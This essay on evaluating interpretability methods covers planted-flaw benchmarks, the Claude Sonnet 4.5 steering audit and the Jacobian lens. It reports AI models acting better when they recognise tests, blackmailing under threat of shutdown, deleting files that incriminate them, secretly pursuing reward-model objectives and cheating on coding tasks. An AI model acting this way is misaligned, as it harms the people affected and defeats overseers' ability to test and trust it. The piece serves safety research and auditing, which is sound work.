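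In *Pando*, researchers planted a decision rule in each of 720 small models. Each model answered yes or no from ten facts, for instance about a car that someone might buy, and its rule depended on one to four of them. To vary how much the models would reveal when asked, the researchers trained some to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's other decisions.

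When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based methods, which are related to saliency maps, raised the agent's accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. *Pando* attributes the difference to the gradients tracking the facts that affected the decision, while the other tools mostly tracked which facts were present. This is Bau's distinction between what a network uses and what it knows.

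Results also vary with the type of flaw planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar test on medical models with planted biases. Three internal tools all helped an agent identify biases about race, but steering made the agent less successful at identifying biases about age than it was without internal tools.

### The realism dilemma

Furman's dilemma was that a planted mechanism tends to be either uncertain or unrealistic. He described it to a co-author of InterpBench, a benchmark built on planted mechanisms. The co-author thought researchers could make such a benchmark realistic enough by gradually improving it.

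The tests in this section avoid the first half of the dilemma because they only require knowing what a model does. Casper and colleagues knew that forks led to "cicada", but not which neurons made the connection, and *Pando* doesn't claim that its models store their rules as decision trees. A method that passes has found what a model does but may still be wrong about how the model does it, so these tests can't replace the ones researchers use on circuits.

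In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much test results depend on how a flaw is planted. (A model organism is a model that researchers have given a flaw in order to study it.) They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in small language models using seven kinds of training, which they adjusted until the quirk appeared about equally often with each kind.

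The versions behaved much the same, but some were far easier to read than others with four internal methods. The ranking also changed from one quirk to the next. The most realistic technique was to work the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering.

Quirks were even harder to find in models trained to imitate another model's answers. Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models and 16.3% for models trained by imitation. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural training texts, whereas imitation uses only text in the teacher model's ordinary style. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which others had recommended to make quirks harder to detect, had no consistent effect.

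These models had only about a billion weights, and a larger model might store a quirk differently. Even so, a good score on models made in one way is weak evidence about models made in another. Someone who tests an activation oracle only on directly trained models could easily overestimate its performance by a factor of two.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator read language models' answers to real users' prompts, picked out unexpected ones, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short piece of code and said that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the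 investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Gemma had inferred the range from the input names instead of calculating it.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs the agent could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. All three tools had helped auditors in tests with planted flaws. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, none of the tools made the agent more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with a second model, with agents from three companies, and after automated attempts overnight to improve the instructions.

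The researchers' explanation is that a planted quirk stands out. If a model has a secret word, the word tends to show up in its activations even when the conversation doesn't mention it, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. In the function example, "max" and "min" were easy to see, but the agent needed to know that they caused the mistake, and the tools hardly ever reported causes. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

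The comparison is not quite fair, because the two kinds of test involve different tasks. An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what is wrong with the model, while the agent in this study already knew the behaviour and had a possible cause to consider. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change the model's activity, such as ablation and steering, because using them would come close to running the experiment. So the tools might still help to find a natural hidden objective, but the study removes the main reason for expecting this, which was their success on planted objectives.

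Supporters of these tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are very few, and for one of them, planning ahead in poetry, the models may have read about earlier work on the topic. But anyone who credits a tool with a discovery should check whether a language model would have guessed it from a description of the behaviour.

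### An easy exam for a young method

*Pando* argues that failure on planted flaws is informative because a method that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to find a complicated one in a large model. This is persuasive when the planted flaw is easier to find than natural ones, as is probably true of a trojan that works on nearly every image. It is less persuasive for a quirk that a model learned by imitation and was trained to hide, since some natural flaws may be more obvious. We learn less from success than from failure, because a method can succeed by detecting traces left by the planting.

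Planted flaws still suit early-stage methods well, because researchers can set the difficulty. They can start with a strong trigger in a small network and show the method examples that contain it, as Casper and colleagues did for saliency maps. If the method succeeds, they can weaken the trigger, withhold the examples and plant the trigger differently. The method only has to make a correct claim, not beat prompting or work on a commercial model. Researchers can also give credit for partial progress. In *Pando*, for example, the researchers recorded whether an agent had named the right facts, even if it got the exact rule wrong.

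A planted flaw also provides the positive control that was missing from the 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons.

Researchers have to avoid tailoring their tools to the planted flaws used to test them. A tool designed to spot concepts that don't belong would do well on many planted quirks but fail on Gemma's arithmetic. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 12 of their 56 models to develop their tools. It would be safer still if people other than the tool builders planted the flaws and kept changing their methods.

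### The six questions

These answers concern feature synthesis, the family of methods that Casper and colleagues tested with trojans.

1. There was no null model. None of the ten surveys used pictures from a network without trojans, so some people may have chosen the smiley face simply because it was the most striking option. A survey with pictures from the original network would show how often that happens.

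2. A synthesised picture does make a risky prediction. If the pictures for "cicada" look like forks, then photographs of forks should produce that answer, which few people would have expected. For this trojan the prediction would hold about three times in ten.

3. The methods recovered some known answers. The best of them did well above chance but stayed below 50%, and none could reliably recover a change of style.

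4. One round of tests can't show a trend. The two new methods were among the best, but so was the older method that they extend.

5. Feature synthesis found triggers without any images that contained them, while most saliency methods had trouble even with such images. Casper and colleagues did not compare it with searching the training data for wrong labels, which is probably where the Bob of Casper's parable would have started.

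6. Researchers have explained the failures only in part. One method was designed for small triggers, so its trouble with whole-image styles is no surprise, but it still failed after the researchers adapted it. They suggest that pictures of inner neurons did badly because a network recognises a trigger through several neurons at once. Nobody lowered the claim to fit these results, and the style trojans remained unsolved.

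## Young methods used in audits of released models

A company about to release a model can't check an interpretability method's findings against a known flaw, as researchers can when they plant one. It also has to decide whether to release the model before anyone knows how reliable its newest methods are. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic altered the model's activations to see whether it behaved well in safety tests only because it recognised them as tests.

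### Subtracting "this is a test"

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, or subtract from them, while the model runs. To make one, they usually write two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as descriptions of tests and descriptions of real situations. They average the activations at one layer over each set and take the difference:

v = (mean activations on test prompts) − (mean activations on real prompts)

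h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activations at that layer, h′ is what replaces them, and α sets the strength of the change. If the two means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), v is (2, 0). Subtracting half of v turns activations of (2.5, 0.8) into (1.5, 0.8). Averaging over a large set of prompts helps because any single pair also differs in irrelevant ways, such as length, and many of these differences cancel out.

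Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that the model took no harmful action in any of 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. But in more than 80% of them, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test. It might recognise other tests without mentioning it, and it might behave worse when a situation doesn't look like a test.

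The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an earlier version from its training. The feature whose activity grew most on the artificial scenarios was labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the growth. Other features with large increases had no obvious connection with tests, including one for colons in structured data. The researchers labelled the features that interested them by hand.

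They then steered the model against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features that seemed related to tests or fiction, such as "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts instead of two averages. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to harmful actions, usually in 1–5% of the scenarios and at most in 8–9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete files that incriminated it, while the steered model did its routine work and then deleted them without comment.

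### What the controls rule out

Strong enough steering in any direction can disrupt a model, so the researchers also steered against ten random autoencoder features, at the same strength as the ten chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no harmful actions in about 1,000 answers (ten features in 100 scenarios each), so chance can hardly explain a rate of 8 or 9 harmful actions in 100. The control is less convincing for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not adjust them to the same size.

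The effect also depended on the scenario:

| Scenarios | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% rate is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers tuned the steering strength by hand for the largest effect that left the text coherent. The result is good evidence that something the vectors changed had been holding back harmful actions, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. That rate could be higher if steering removed only part of the model's recognition of tests, or much lower if real users seldom put the model in such situations.

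We also can't be sure what the vectors changed. Anthropic mentions that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, or that a vector may mix recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature may also make a model less suspicious of everything, including genuine requests from criminals. The steered model's most common failure was going along with harmful instructions, which a gullible model would also do in a real situation. The prompt pairs are less open to this objection because they state only whether a situation is real.

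Another check used 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version of the model, which sometimes misbehaved by itself. Among answers that did not mention a test, four of the features predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the variation in the model's natural behaviour.

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when steered, behaved no worse than its unsteered predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, took harmful actions in about 11% of the artificial scenarios. But Anthropic expects that the older models also behave better when they recognise a test, so a fair comparison would steer them too.

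Google DeepMind's interpretability team later used this audit as its leading example of useful interpretability, and credited the researchers with fixing a broken evaluation. The researchers showed that the evaluation was unreliable, which is valuable, but fixing it would require finding out how the model behaves in situations it takes to be real.

### Models that describe activations

The auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 already suspected that it recognised tests. Auditors who don't know what to suspect would rather have a readable account of whatever the activations contain, which the activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders of the previous section are meant to provide. A natural-language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in place of the latents. One model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from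 that text.

A language model can write a fluent description whether or not the activations support it. Suppose the activations come from the sentence "The dog limped into the surgery", and the description is "a worried owner is bringing an injured dog to the vet". The activations may well contain the dog and the injury, but the describing model may have added the worried owner because such stories usually have one. Checking that a second model can reconstruct the activations from the description is only a weak safeguard, since that model can ignore the owner and still reconstruct them well.

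Both tools helped auditors with planted flaws, but in the study by Karvonen and colleagues they didn't help with behaviour that nobody had planted. The descriptions could still have been true but useless. A more direct test of whether they were invented would change one fact in the input at a time. If the description still mentions the worried owner when the sentence is about a stray dog that wandered in alone, the describing model is making the owner up. Activations from an untrained network would provide a null model.

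### Reading activations one word at a time

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that can't make up a story, because it only ranks single words. They published it at Anthropic in July 2026 and call it the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text. The calculation resembles the gradient behind a saliency map, but it runs from the middle of the network to the output and averages over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

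J = average of ∂(final activations, here or later) / ∂(activations at this layer)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's table for turning final activations into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying J by W gives each word a direction. Suppose the direction for "dog" is (0.5, 0.2) and the direction for "car" is (−0.3, 0.4). If we leave out the rescaling, activations of (2, 1) give "dog" a score of 1.2 and "car" a score of −0.2, so the lens lists "dog" first.

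On a single prompt, a change might make "dog" more likely only because the prompt asks for an animal. Averaging over many prompts leaves the changes that make the model more likely to output "dog" in general. An older technique, the logit lens, omits J and treats middle-layer activations as if they were final-layer ones, which works badly in the earlier layers.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens's output just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, the model answered "Rugby". This result alone proves little, since the method is designed to find directions that make a model say particular words.

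In a more informative follow-up, the researchers split each concept's full activation pattern into a part they could build from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

The lens also found words that the model was not about to write. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the lens listed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

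The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains it by contrasting thoughts that people can describe with processes they can't, such as controlling posture. Anthropic invited two of the theory's main authors and several other researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when it continued the text, it kept writing in Spanish. The theory predicts this split between deliberate answers and routine processing, which few people would have guessed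 without it. An auditor can use the result without deciding how closely a language model resembles a brain.

### The lens in audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a scenario in which the model learns from emails that it will be shut down and that it could blackmail someone over an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests. The share of answers in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

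This agrees with the 2025 audit, although the researchers had found the directions in a different way. Both studies involved the same company and model. Neel Nanda, who contributed to the commentary, also pointed out that removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test". This would confound the result, because a model that has just written "this is a test" will probably act differently from one that hasn't. He still expected some real effect, because the unaltered model attempted no blackmail even in answers that didn't mention a test. Researchers could settle this by banning the same words from the output while leaving the activations alone. If blackmail rose just as much, the internal explanation would lose most of its support.

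The lens did well on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to secretly seek high scores from its scoring system. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words even when someone asked for 17 × 23, and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word.

In a second test, models from a series trained to cheat at programming tasks were given a harmless request for a program that checks card numbers. The lens listed "fake" and "secretly". However, these words were already prominent in its output for a version trained on documents about cheating but not yet on cheating itself. The lens may partly have detected the subject of the documents, which is the problem with planted flaws described in the previous section.

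### A replication with some failures

Anthropic gave Nanda an early copy of the paper, and he and two junior researchers tried to repeat its main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he reports that the results across languages and on spelling mistakes replicated. Swapping the item the model had thought of had a weak effect in the expected direction, and telling the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

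Two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could first work out "France" and then "Paris". In the middle layers of Claude, swapping the country changed the answer more than swapping the city did, which suggests the model was using the country as a step. In Qwen, swapping the city always had the larger effect. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, and he blames the other failures on a weaker model or mistakes by his team. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them.

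The team also discovered that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens often listed Chinese expressions meaning "what does this mean". Steering against them made Qwen more likely to miss a pun. The team chose the prompts by hand and calls the finding preliminary, but it is a good sign when outsiders quickly learn something new with a method. Anthropic chose the commentators, so their review is not fully independent. It is somewhat more credible because Nanda works for a competitor and published the failures along with the successes.

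Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that the lens can partly read. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. In Anthropic's trial with an auditing agent, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural-language autoencoders in some settings. He found this encouraging, but he did not trust natural-language autoencoders enough to be confident that the trial's answer key was right.

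### Interpretability in the system cards

Anthropic devoted about 26 pages of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card to the model's internals and recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing before release. However, it chose its level of safeguards based on tests of what the model could do, for instance in biology and AI research, and a survey of its own researchers. When judging the model's character, it used the internal evidence mainly to qualify the behavioural results. Anthropic also wrote that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that it wanted to see the model act in fully realistic situations as well.

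The card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, follows the same pattern. Anthropic reports improvements on several behavioural measures, then adds that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching closely. Here, too, interpretability gives a reason to trust the behavioural scores less, and neither card uses interpretability as proof that a model is safe.

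### Amodei's deadline and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would probably find most serious problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He thought a model's behaviour was poor evidence about deception, and compared relying on it to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

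He would bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" might exist by 2026 or 2027, so he called for more researchers, public disclosure of safety practices, and export controls on chips to gain time. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not want governments to require scans yet, because the methods were too immature for anyone to say what a law should specify.

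Nanda, who once believed the opposite, replied in 2025 that interpretability would probably not find deception reliably. Current methods miss things, and researchers can't measure how much because they have no known correct answers to compare against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their tidy mechanisms. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools can't read it. The hardest problem is showing that a model has no mechanism for deception, since an auditor who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

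Nanda accepted Amodei's criticism of behavioural tests but thought that people often applied it inconsistently. They reject behavioural tests because a clever model could fool them, then recommend interpretability without asking whether it would meet the same standard. He called this an isolated demand for rigour. He doubted that either kind of method would be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, and he was unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

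The two disagree less than this suggests. Amodei never claimed that interpretability was the only reliable approach, as Nanda acknowledged in a correction. Nanda wanted the research to continue, and proposed steering a model so that it no longer treats a test as a test. They mainly disagree about how good the methods will become. On the evidence so far, Nanda's forecast looks better. Commenting on the Jacobian lens in 2026, he wrote that "basically no existing interpretability technique" can be relied on to flag everything important. It is too early to judge Amodei's longer forecast of five to ten years.

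### When weak evidence is enough

Nanda's alternative was to combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 of every 100 dangerous models and an internal method catches 40 of the 100. Together they miss 12 if the internal method catches 40% of the models that the tests miss, but they still miss 20 if it catches only models that the tests also catch. An immature method can therefore be worth using even when it is much worse than the existing tests, provided that it catches some of the models they miss. Audits seldom measure how much an internal method's failures overlap with those of behavioural tests. The overlap could be large if, for example, the internal method and the behavioural test both depend on the model having put its suspicions into words.

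An alarm and a clean result also deserve different weight. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are deceptive, and an internal method raises an alarm on 3 of these and on 9 of the 90 honest ones. An alarm then raises the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to 25%, which is plenty of reason to investigate further. A clean result lowers it only to about 8%. A clean result will be similarly weak evidence for any method that misses most of what it looks for.

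So an immature method can support a decision to delay a release, improve a test or watch a model more closely, because a false alarm usually wastes only time and effort. It should not replace a behavioural test or be the basis for a claim that a model is safe. By this standard, Anthropic was right to use steering to question the 0% result, but it needed stronger evidence than the audit provided for its reassurance that the steered model was no worse than older ones.

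Companies also run these audits on their own models and choose the vectors, steering strengths and examples themselves. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is more credible because its main finding was inconvenient for Anthropic. For findings that favour the company to be credible, outsiders would need to choose the vectors and steering strength before seeing any results.

### The six questions

These answers cover steering, as used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and the methods that describe activations in words.

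1. Random features produced no harmful actions on the artificial scenarios, which is a good control for steering with the chosen features. The lens found no sign of a hidden objective in the comparison model. Neither check used an untrained network.

2. The prediction that steering would uncover misbehaviour held on the artificial scenarios, held weakly for research sabotage and failed for financial crimes. The lens made the riskier predictions, such as the swap that changed Claude's answers about a Spanish text while it went on writing Spanish.

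3. The lens found words that fitted a planted objective. Activation oracles recovered some planted quirks, though much less often when a model had learned the quirk by imitation. Steering towards honesty misled auditors more often than it helped them.

4. It is too early to see a trend. The second experiment on test recognition agreed with the first, but its confound remains. The lens has had one outside replication, in which some of the main results held and others failed.

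5. Anthropic compared steering with random features and older models, but not with simply making the scenarios more realistic. The lens beat the logit lens and costs far less to prepare than a natural-language autoencoder. On natural behaviour, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders did not improve on reading the conversation.

6. Anthropic has suggested why steering works in some scenarios and not in others, but says that it doesn't yet understand the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues know that the basic lens misses concepts that need more than one word and have begun to extend it. The failures on Qwen have possible explanations but no repair.
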